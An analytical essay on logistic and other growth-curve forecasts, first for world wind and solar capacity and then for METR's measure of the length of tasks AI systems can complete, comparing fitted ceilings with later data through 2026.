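In *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (2017), Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes fitted logistic curves to the world's wind and solar capacity (the most power the equipment can deliver) up to 2015. By the end of that year, capacity had reached 433 gigawatts (GW) for wind and 229 GW for solar. For the two together, the fit gave a rate α of 0.28 to 0.31 a year, a midpoint between 2015 and 2017, and a ceiling between 1,218 and 1,633 GW. They expected capacity to level off at about 1,600 GW around 2030, or 1,800 GW in their most optimistic case.

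Global wind and solar capacity passed the forecast ceiling of 1,600 GW in about 2021. According to the Energy Institute, wind and solar generated about 5,500 terawatt-hours in 2025. A gigawatt of wind turbines produces roughly 2.3 terawatt-hours a year and a gigawatt of solar panels roughly 1.3, so generating that much took about 3,300 GW, twice the ceiling.

Hansen and colleagues based their case on falling percentage growth, which they regarded as a clear sign of a logistic curve. The table shows their solar data, with the last two columns calculated from the first.

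| Year | Solar capacity (GW) | Added that year (GW) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 70.5 | 30.2 | 56% |
| 2012 | 100.5 | 30.0 | 35% |
| 2013 | 138.9 | 38.4 | 32% |
| 2014 | 178.4 | 39.5 | 25% |
| 2015 | 229.4 | 51.0 | 25% |

Percentage growth did fall, but it also falls on a Gompertz curve, and even when a technology adds the same amount every year. The yearly additions were still rising, which is hard to reconcile with the fit. For solar alone, the fit gave a midpoint in 2013 or 2014 and a ceiling of 314 to 397 GW. With values from the middle of the fitted ranges (α = 0.51 and M = 355 GW), a logistic curve never adds more than αM/4, or about 45 GW a year, but the world had already added 51 GW in 2015.

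Hansen and colleagues list in their appendix the solar industry's forecast of 461 GW by 2019, well above the fitted ceiling. When they added the industry's five figures up to 2020 to the data and refitted the curve, solar's ceiling more than doubled, to between 665 and 851 GW. Capacity in 2025 was five times as large as in 2015 and still rising, so the data up to 2015 covered at most a fifth of the growth. Wagenvoort found that fitted ceilings can still be too low when the data cover 30% of the curve.

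Hansen and colleagues had tested the method on two older technologies. They fitted European hydropower and world nuclear capacity using only data from before 1985, and the estimated ceilings were within 20% of the eventual levels. However, hydropower had passed its midpoint in the late 1960s and nuclear power in 1982 or 1983, so the test covered only the easier case of estimating a ceiling after the midpoint.

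The logistic curve fitted European solar capacity closely but greatly underestimated its ceiling. The fit put the ceiling at 95 to 104 GW, and 97 GW was already installed by 2015. Annual additions had fallen from 22 GW in 2011 to 7 GW in 2014, as Germany, Spain and Italy cut their subsidies. Panels later became much cheaper, gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the European Union alone now has more than 300 GW.

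Their conclusion that wind and solar would probably supply much less than 10% of the world's energy in 2030 may hold up longer. In 2025 the two supplied about 3% by energy content and 7% to 8% by the substitution method.

### Scenarios that levelled off and trends that did not

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which publishes new energy scenarios every year, also underestimated solar. *Beyond 2050* (Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy, 2025) compares older IEA scenarios with the record up to 2023 and finds that they consistently underestimated solar's growth. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, describes the pattern: each new scenario assumed that annual installations would level off, but they kept growing. Forecasting level additions places the midpoint of the S-curve in the current year, so the IEA in effect repeated Hansen and colleagues' mistake every year.

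In the IEA's defence, its main scenario describes what would happen if governments kept to the policies they had already announced, and is not meant as a prediction. It is therefore of little help to investors or grid operators who need a forecast.

Extrapolating the trend without a ceiling gave the opposite error. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) fitted solar's past growth and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027 if that growth continued. The paper presents this as an illustration of what was possible, and points out that a similar forecast for nuclear power in 1980 would have been far too optimistic. In 2025 solar's share was 3.8% even by the substitution method, so it would have to grow about fivefold in two years to reach 20%.

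### The steepest slope instead of the ceiling

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) studied countries individually in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*. According to their own summary of the study, the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, they took the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity, and kept those where wind or solar had passed 1% of production. They fitted S-shaped growth models to each national record and checked whether the country had passed the point of fastest growth. If it had, they recorded the growth rate at that point, in percentage points of the country's electricity supply per year.

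Maximum growth averaged 0.8 percentage points a year for onshore wind and 0.6 for solar. The middle half of countries ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 for wind and from 0.4 to 0.9 for solar. Ireland reached 2.6 points with wind and Chile 1.8 with solar, but large countries rarely exceeded 1.5 for wind, as in Britain, or 1.1 for solar, as in Japan.

The steepest slope of a logistic curve, αM/4, is less uncertain than the ceiling M because growth changes little near its peak, as the formula 4f(1 − f) for Hubbert's oil curve implies. The table shows the estimates a forecaster would get by dating the peak wrongly, taking that year's growth as the maximum, and doubling that year's level to get the ceiling. The true maximum growth and the true ceiling are both 100.

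| True position on the curve when the forecaster dates the peak | Estimated ceiling | Estimated maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the ceiling | 60 | 84 |
| 40% | 80 | 96 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 120 | 96 |

A fit that underestimates the ceiling by 20% underestimates the maximum growth by only 4%. The choice of curve also affects the maximum growth less than it affects the ceiling. A logistic and a Gompertz curve with the same peak in growth imply different ceilings, but the growth at that peak comes from the yearly figures.

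The advantage disappears if growth has not yet peaked. In the example with readings in years 4, 6 and 8, a 5% error in the last reading raised the estimated ceiling from 100 to 183 and the estimated maximum slope from 12.5 to about 22. Cherp and colleagues therefore measured the slope only in countries where growth had peaked. But a forecaster can judge whether growth has peaked only from the fitted curve, and a second burst of growth after the fit can set a new maximum.

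Cherp and colleagues compared their national maxima with scenarios that keep global warming to 1.5°C. In half of these scenarios, wind grows worldwide by more than 1.3 percentage points a year and solar by more than 1.4. In a quarter, solar grows by more than 3.3. Countries that adopted wind and solar later had not reached higher maxima than the pioneers. Cherp and colleagues' explanation is that latecomers benefit from cheaper technology, but their economic and political conditions tend to be less favourable, which offsets the benefit. According to the Breakthrough Institute, solar even seemed to grow more slowly in late adopters.

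Solar has since grown much faster than these figures suggested. It supplied 5.3% of the world's electricity in 2023 and nearly 9% in 2025, when it generated 2,811 of about 32,000 terawatt-hours. Its global share rose by roughly 1.7 percentage points a year, well above Japan's 1.1 and almost equal to Chile's 1.8. Wind's share has grown by only about half a point a year since 2021, below the national average that Cherp and colleagues found.

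### A short acceleration, then pulses

The same research group later concluded that the S-curve was the wrong shape for most countries. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) divides national growth into phases. Growth is small and erratic in the formative phase, which ends in a take-off. Growth then accelerates briefly, but the acceleration ends when the technology supplies only about 3% of the country's electricity. A long phase of roughly steady growth follows, with pulses of faster and slower expansion. The average pace in this phase, called the cruising speed, is about 0.7 percentage points a year, lower than the first peak. The middle half of countries lies between 0.4 and 1.5 points for wind and between 0.3 and 1.9 for solar.

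Suppose that solar supplies 3% of a country's electricity and its share is growing by 0.7 percentage points a year, or 23% of its current level. From this starting point, solar supplies 31% after ten years if growth stays exponential, 10% if it continues at 0.7 points a year, and 5.9% if it follows a logistic curve with its midpoint at 3%. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so a midpoint of 3% implies a ceiling of 6%.

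A companion paper, *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), by Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, explains how to find the pulses. The analyst first locates the take-off with a statistical test for a lasting increase in the slope, and discards the earlier data. The median share at take-off was 0.8% for onshore wind and 1% for solar. The analyst then fits a logistic to the data up to each successive year and calculates the latest reading as a fraction of the fitted ceiling. If this fraction rises above 50% and later falls back, the country has passed one peak in growth and begun another pulse.

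In the companion paper's charts of individual countries, a later pulse of wind or solar growth was faster than the first in Greece, Australia and China. Later pulses were about as fast as the first or slower in Mexico, the United States, India and Japan. Croatia and South Korea had only one pulse, and growth was still accelerating in Hungary and Bangladesh.

Policy appears to explain much of the timing of wind power's growth. *Re-accelerating wind power in Europe* (Vetier and Vinichenko, 2026) covers four decades of onshore wind in the 18 largest EU countries. In 16 of them, growth departed strongly from an S-curve. The first acceleration typically ended when wind supplied about 4% of electricity, as governments withdrew or weakened their support. In 13 countries growth later sped up again, usually after governments restored support, although higher electricity prices probably drove several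 of the pulses after 2020. Later peaks in growth were about as high as the first, but average growth after the first peak was about a quarter below it. Germany was the one outlier, which the study links to unusually far-reaching reforms that went beyond subsidies.

The dates match well, but they do not settle the direction of cause and effect. Subsidy bills, local opposition and strain on the grid all grow with the number of turbines. A government might cut support because growth has become expensive or unpopular, and growth might have slowed even without the cut. Growth returned when support did, which is better evidence because it shows that the market was not full. Research on Germany also undermines the idea that a mature technology needs less help. *Accelerating technology growth through policy interventions* finds that the number and variety of German policies for onshore wind increased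 as deployment grew, and that payments for new wind power fell more slowly than the technology's cost.

### The hindcast and the upper bound

In hindcasts, the measures developed by Jakhmola and colleagues predicted later growth better than two common methods, extending the latest year-on-year growth and using the parameters of a fitted S-curve. *Beyond S-Curves*, their preprint from February 2026, adds that the measures were more robust than analogies with historical technologies. The reason is largely the one shown in the table of misdated peaks. When they cut national series short and refitted the curves, the estimated ceilings changed a great deal, while the estimated peak growth was fairly stable.

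They also find that peak growth in the front-runner countries is a reliable upper bound on world growth. World growth is an average of national growth, weighted by how much electricity each country produces. Suppose three countries of equal size can each reach 1.5 points a year. In a year when one is at its peak and the others grow by 0.8 and 0.1 points, the average is 0.8. It could reach 1.5 only if all three peaked at once. The world can therefore exceed the front-runners' peak growth only if latecomers reach much higher peaks.

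The bound depends on which countries count as front-runners. Taking the fastest large country in the 2021 study as the limit for solar would have given Japan's 1.1 points a year, which the world has since exceeded. Global growth has so far stayed just below Chile's 1.8 points a year. Each new national record raises the bound, so it is more useful for rejecting extreme scenarios, such as 3.3 points a year worldwide, than for predicting the actual pace.

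To turn national growth into a world forecast, Jakhmola and colleagues built a model called PROLONG. It works in four steps:

1. They simulate 13,000 imaginary worlds, each with 150 countries that take off at different times. Each country follows one logistic curve or the sum of two, with random noise added.
2. They cut the simulated national records short, as if the forecast date had arrived, and measure α and the peak growth in the countries that have passed their peak.
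3. A machine-learning program learns how these early national measurements relate to the α and peak growth of the whole simulated world.
4. They feed in the real national measurements, and the program returns a range of values for the real world.

The world forecast still uses a logistic curve, but its ceiling is only a by-product, calculated as four times the peak growth divided by the rate constant α. The forecasters warn against treating it as a firm estimate.

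For the hindcast they used data up to 2015 to predict the shares of the world's electricity in 2023.

| Method | Onshore wind, 2023 | Solar, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic fitted to world data | 5% | 1.5% |
| Exponential fitted to world data | 13% | 12% |
| PROLONG, median | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

The logistic forecast was too low and the exponential forecast too high for both technologies, while PROLONG missed by less than a percentage point each time. The comparison also covered gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones, and forecasts up to 30 years ahead. On an error scale where a forecast three times too high scores 1, PROLONG usually scored below 0.5, while the simple curves often scored above 1.

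This is good evidence against fitting one curve to the world total, but it probably overstates PROLONG's accuracy. Jakhmola and colleagues built versions with single curves, double curves and a mixture, and for each technology kept the version that did best in the hindcasts. They also designed the model after seeing that growth comes in pulses, which a forecaster in 2015 would not have known. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) reports overfitting, selective use of data and ad hoc assumptions in several recent forecasting models of a similar kind, and examines one model of solar and wind deployment in detail.

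The first two years since the hindcast are a tougher test. PROLONG's median path for solar levels off at 21% of the world's electricity and takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling, so solar's share never grows by more than about 1.2 percentage points a year. It has recently grown by about 1.7. To match the median forecast of 12.3% in 2030, growth would have to slow to about 0.7 points a year. At the recent pace, solar would reach about 17% by then, close to the model's 95th percentile of 18.1%. Onshore wind is behind the model's forecast. The median for 2030 is 13.4%, but all wind power, including offshore, supplied only about 8.5% in 2025.

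The blogger needsofthemany98 reports in *Stop Calling It Exponential Growth* that the research firm BloombergNEF and the trade association SolarPower Europe both forecast fewer solar installations in 2026 than in 2025, and new records by 2027 or 2028. If they are right, a logistic curve fitted at the end of 2026 will probably place the midpoint in 2025 and forecast a low ceiling, much as Hansen and colleagues did with the European data.

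### Forecasting from falling costs

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, start from costs instead of deployment. They use Wright's law, which says that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. With x for cumulative production and c for cost, and x₀ and c₀ for their starting values:

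c = c₀ · (x/x₀)^(−ω)

For example, if cost falls by 20% per doubling, ω is 0.32. When production grows by 44% a year, the average for solar energy over 30 years, cost falls by 11% a year. This is close to the long-run decline of about 10% a year that Way and colleagues report. If production growth slows to 20% a year, cost falls by only 6% a year.

Earlier users of Wright's law usually gave a single forecast. Way and colleagues add random shocks to the equation to calculate a probability range, which is wider for technologies with more volatile or shorter records. In earlier tests of the method, researchers made about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. The errors were about as large as the formula predicted. When Way and colleagues tested the method on energy technologies, most later costs of solar, wind and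 batteries fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen, because their record was short and volatile.

The large models that inform climate policy did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or 80% over the decade, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection. Many models also assumed a minimum cost, and actual costs fell below several of these minimums. Way and colleagues therefore assume no minimum. That is reasonable on the record so far, but a solar plant also needs land, labour and a grid connection, whose costs may not fall with the cost of panels.

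Wright's law predicts what a technology will cost once the world has built a given amount of it, but not how much the world will build. Way and colleagues therefore use three deployment scenarios, and conclude that a rapid transition away from fossil fuels would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on them. In the rapid scenario, clean technologies keep growing at about their recent exponential rates for roughly another decade before they level off.

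Solar and wind have recently grown more slowly than their long-run averages. Solar generation grew by about 28% a year between 2021 and 2025, down from an earlier 44%, and wind grew by about 10% a year, down from 23%. Electrolysers have spread far more slowly than their makers planned. Solar has done better on cost, with panel prices more than halving since 2022. However, Chinese factories were producing more panels than they could sell, so part of that fall may reflect thin profit margins instead of learning.

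Way and colleagues acknowledge that cumulative production does not directly cause costs to fall, but it is easy to measure and correlates with things that do, such as research and effort. Low cost also leads to fast growth less reliably than it seems to. Wind turbines became cheaper while European countries kept adding wind power at about the same pace. Solar supports the cost-based view better, because the whole world now adds it almost as fast as the quickest countries did before 2021.

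Wagenvoort's thesis gives very different long-term forecasts from PROLONG. He fitted an asymmetric S-curve to world data, using regularities in his 120 historical records to limit the possible parameters. His median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, two and a half times the world's current electricity generation, with a 90% interval from 13,000 to 470,000. If electricity generation doubles by 2050, PROLONG's median solar share of 21% would come to about 13,000, at the very bottom of that interval. For wind, PROLONG's forecast is higher. Its median share of 26% would be about 16,000 from onshore turbines alone, while Wagenvoort's median is about 5,000. Solar's world total is still accelerating, so a method based on it projects far more growth than one based on countries that have already slowed. Recent growth fits Wagenvoort's forecasts better for both solar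 and wind, but the top of his solar interval is 36 times the bottom, which is too wide to be much help in planning.

### Regularities, not causes

In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) argues that problems with S-curves usually come from how people interpret them. He groups the common mistakes into six types: level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon. Overconfident fits are especially likely for technologies in their formative phase. He considers an S-curve an empirical regularity that can summarise past growth and provide a benchmark for forecasts, but not a mechanism or a universal law. Hansen and colleagues had earlier listed possible reasons for a slowdown, such as solar panels all producing at midday and driving down the price of their own electricity, but said that their data could not show which of them, if any, was responsible.

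Optimistic forecasts can also misuse the S-curve. The Trouble's *The Clean Energy Transition Is Not Inevitable* quotes the think tank Carbon Tracker, which says that a successful technology typically reaches a tipping point at 5 to 10% of its market and passes 50% within a couple more years. In national data, the growth of wind and solar usually stopped accelerating before the supposed tipping point. Tankwa warns that careless use of S-curves turns politically contested changes into "stories of inevitability".

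He also insists that cumulative stocks, yearly additions and market shares are not interchangeable. In the solar data up to 2015, for example, the percentage growth rate of capacity was falling while the gigawatts added each year were rising, so one analyst could report a slowdown and another an acceleration from the same table.

Sales of equipment continue after capacity stops growing, because equipment wears out. Suppose that solar capacity follows a logistic with a ceiling of 10,000 GW and an α of 0.2, and that panels last 30 years on average. Expansion peaks at 500 GW a year and then falls toward zero, but in the long run owners still need to replace about 333 GW a year. A manufacturer who used the capacity curve to forecast sales would miss this replacement demand. In simulations by Le Bihan and colleagues, production overshoots and then swings up and down if the build-out is fast compared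 with the life of the equipment. For solar panels, the swings could be 15 to 60% of world production.

Solar's share of electricity also depends on total demand. If solar supplies 10 of a country's 100 terawatt-hours and adds 2 more in a year, its share rises to 12%. If demand also grows by 5%, the share rises only to 11.4%. A country that builds the same amount of solar every year will therefore see its solar share grow more and more slowly if its electricity use is rising.

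## The length of tasks AI systems can complete: a slowdown fitted in early 2026

The ability of an AI system, unlike solar capacity, has no natural unit, so researchers had to choose one before they could fit a curve to it. In 2025 METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed using the length of the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. METR found that this length had grown exponentially since 2019. In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to nearly the same data and concluded that the fastest growth was already over.

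### Ability in hours of human work

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks ranged from small programming jobs to research problems that take an expert about eight hours. AI systems then attempted the same tasks, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each system, METR relates the chance of success p to the time t that a person needs:

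ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

This is a logit line with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis instead of the date. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. But its results vary widely among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

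The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the system works on it. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

METR then plots ln h against each system's release date and fits a straight line, which means h grows exponentially. The line explained 98% of the variation, with a doubling time of about seven months. METR prefers hours to a test score because a score cannot exceed 100%, so progress on any fixed test must eventually flatten.

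METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, which fitted much worse than the exponential. It rejected the logistic because it saw no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is fitted, as happened in the simulated examples with three readings.

### A midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used least squares to fit a three-parameter logistic to the horizons of the 15 systems that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The unit is evidently square minutes, so a typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic and 18 for the exponential.

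Ge and colleagues did not consider the comparison fair, because they had measured the errors on the same data they used for the fit and the two curves minimised different quantities. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The title of the conference version, *Position*, states more bluntly that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

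The fit also implies a ceiling of twice the horizon at the midpoint, 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July, had one of 110 minutes. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes at the midpoint, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, had already reached 79% of that ceiling. The fit therefore appeared to satisfy Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb.

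### Minutes or logarithms

The two teams disagreed mainly because METR minimised squared errors in ln h, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. As with the logit regression, the choice of scale determines which readings most affect the fit.

To rise from 50% to 79% of its ceiling in the 166 days between the midpoint and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the fitted logistic needs a growth rate of about 2.9 a year, which corresponds to an early doubling time of 2.9 months. The same curve gives GPT-4, in March 2023, a horizon of about 20 seconds, while the measured horizon was about 4 minutes, twelve times as long. The table compares that error with the error of a hypothetical curve that puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 91 minutes instead of 162.

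| System | Measured horizon (minutes) | Value on the curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 0.34 | 13 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 | 91 | 5,041 | 0.33 |

When error is measured in minutes, the miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds almost 400 times as much to the total as the miss on GPT-4, and alone it would produce nearly the whole error of 340 that Ge and colleagues report for METR's exponential. In logarithms it adds about an eighteenth as much as the GPT-4 miss. A curve fitted in minutes can therefore fit the years before 2024 poorly and bend to follow the last few systems. A curve fitted in logarithms also has to match the slow doubling of the early years with the same α, and a logistic with so low a rate cannot fit the data with a midpoint in 2025.

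Logarithms suit these data better because the longest horizons are also the least certain. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a range of 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of about 2.2 in each direction.

Still, the latest readings showed a hint of a slowdown. The horizon doubled about every five and a half months from GPT-4 to o3, but took nearly nine months to double from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Yule's rule would have allowed a logistic for that stretch. But if the true horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 350 minutes, the doubling time was under four months, so the apparent slowdown depended on one very uncertain number.

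### What METR has published since

The implied ceiling was already out of date when the preprint appeared on 9 February 2026. METR had added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its series on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In a January note published by METR (2026), one of its lead researchers wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months.

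| System | Date METR published its estimate | 50% horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra and others | November 2026 | about a work week | about 12 |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 came out eleven days after the preprint. Its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to test the system properly. Even the lower end is above the 3.4-hour ceiling. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, but the estimate would have had to fall by more than 70% to drop below the ceiling.

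METR had also enlarged its task set in January 2026, so the new tasks might have produced the growth. But when METR (2026) combined the new estimates with the old ones for early systems, the long-run doubling time was still 196 days. By May the set was again running short of hard tasks, and METR warned on its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A flattening after that point could have resulted solely from the lack of harder tasks.

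METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and covers much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of about a work week for the latest systems.

The seven-month exponential was also too low. Cotra, who works at METR, calculated in January that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Allowing for a possible acceleration, Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Systems reached roughly 40 hours weeks before the end of the year. METR's trend was therefore too low by a factor of about two, and the logistic by a factor of twelve.

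### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which progress comes from two technologies. One is the base system, which improves with more data and greater size. The other is reasoning, meaning that developers train the system to work through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first system of this kind. The horizon is

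h = A · b(t) · (1 + B · r(t))

where b and r are logistic curves that rise from 0 to 1, A and B are constants, and r counts only for systems that reason. In the component logistics for US oil, a new wave added a fixed amount to the total. Here the second wave multiplies what the first has achieved, because reasoning is of little use without a capable base system.

Ge and colleagues fitted this model to the individual successes and failures instead of to the horizons. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

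This gives a rough ceiling for the second model. After its midpoint, r can only rise from a half to 1, so h can no longer double once base ability has levelled off. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a seven-month doubling time gives about 5.7 hours in July 2026, so the ceiling is around 11 hours at most. By November the latest systems were at more than three times that ceiling.

The model's fit was weaker evidence than it appeared. The mean squared error in minutes was 204 with logistic curves for b and r and 2,875 with exponentials, which Ge and colleagues took as a sign that S-shaped growth was more plausible within their framework. But the version with exponentials contains METR's plain exponential as a special case, when B is close to zero. If Ge and colleagues had fitted both by the same criterion, the version with exponentials could not have done noticeably worse than METR's curve. Its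 error was more than eight times as large, so much of the ranking must come from fitting the curves by one criterion and scoring them by another.

### How a product of S-curves can look exponential

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version with k logistic curves multiplied together. Each has a ceiling of 1 and a rate of 1, and their midpoints are at times w, 2w and so on up to kw, with w at least 2:

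f(t) = σ(t − w) · σ(t − 2w) · … · σ(t − kw), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The proof depends on the fact that a component is close to 1 after its midpoint and close to an exponential before it. Before time 0 all k components are growing, so f is proportional to exp(kt), to within a factor of five. After the last midpoint f always lies between 1/4 and 1, so there is almost no growth left. In between, the exponents of the components that are still growing add up, which gives approximately

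f(t) ≈ exp(−(w/2)(k − t/w)²)

They describe this middle period as exponential growth with a decaying base, lasting until the last midpoint. This understates the effect of the decay. The percentage growth rate is roughly the number of components still growing, so it falls by 1 each time a component passes its midpoint. With three components and w = 4, the rate is 2.98 at time 0, 2.0 at time 6, 1.0 at time 10 and 0.12 at time 14. A forecaster would see that slowdown on a logarithmic plot long before the last component levelled off, but there is no such steady slowdown in METR's data.

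Ge and colleagues' equation behaves differently because of the 1 in the bracket. Reasoning has little effect on h at first, then adds growth as base ability levels off. A series of such components can closely imitate an exponential. Suppose that each component eventually multiplies the horizon by 100 and at first grows at a rate of 1.19 a year, a seven-month doubling time, and that a new one arrives every 3.9 years. The doubling time then stays at seven months as long as new components keep arriving. The table shows what happens if one of them is the last.

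| Time relative to the last component's midpoint | Doubling time of the whole (months) |
|---|---|
| 4 years before | 7.1 |
| 2 years before | 7.7 |
| 1 year before | 9.1 |
| At the midpoint | 14 |
| 1 year after | 30 |
| 2 years after | 82 |

Two years before the midpoint, nobody could tell this series from an exponential, because the difference between them is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's own doubling time. The data up to that date are also the same whether or not another component follows. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found the same problem in the real data. Four reasonable growth models fitted METR's results equally well and gave similar curves for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

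### Whether another component arrives

Ge and colleagues rightly conclude from their model that the forecaster has to judge whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave that question to people who know the field. They see METR's exponential as an implicit forecast that breakthroughs will keep coming. That fairly describes the past decade, but the pattern may not continue. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example from aviation, where the record airspeed rose through three or four generations of technology.

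*METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers were rapidly increasing the share of their computing budget used for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning, and that share can't keep growing so fast once it is large. This argument draws on knowledge of the field that the horizon data don't contain, and it allows for a slower pace without a ceiling. A doubling time of 3.6 months is the same as tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November 2026, though the forecast runs for another year.

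The record also suggests that the two-part model's second component was the wrong size. The reasoning curve was supposed to keep growth at its earlier pace for a while and then fade. Instead, growth on a logarithmic scale became about three times as fast as an 11-month doubling time implies, and roughly twice as fast as METR's original seven-month trend. Ge and colleagues had only about a year of data on reasoning systems, all from the early part of the curve, where estimates of a ceiling are least reliable.

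### A unit that stretches

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned the time horizon as a unit. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that was the same for all systems. They estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 systems using item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. They repeatedly fitted their models to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their predictions were slightly better than those of a refined version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy.

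Their curve is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 5. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph. The correction mostly affects systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, in the years around GPT-4.

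Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. They plotted their ability scores without converting them to time, rescaled them to METR's axis, and got a graph almost identical to METR's. This is reassuring about the trend so far, but it also implies that METR's graph may track a general ability score better than it tracks task length.

The main lesson for fitting an S-curve is that a doubling of the horizon can represent a large gain in ability or a small one, whereas a tonne of steel is the same size in every year of a substitution. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the present range of tasks. If difficulty climbs steeply for tasks longer than a week, horizons will level off while ability keeps improving, and the ceiling of a logistic fitted to them will come partly from the tasks. If difficulty is flat there, a small improvement in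 ability will lengthen horizons sharply.

The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. In the January 2026 set, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not reconcile the 3.4-hour ceiling with the later readings, because it would multiply both by the same factor. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, since it would change the shape of the curve. One possible source of such an error, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR may have assigned stronger people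 to the harder tasks.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check, unlike most jobs. METR found that AI systems' success rate drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running the automatic check. Its November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

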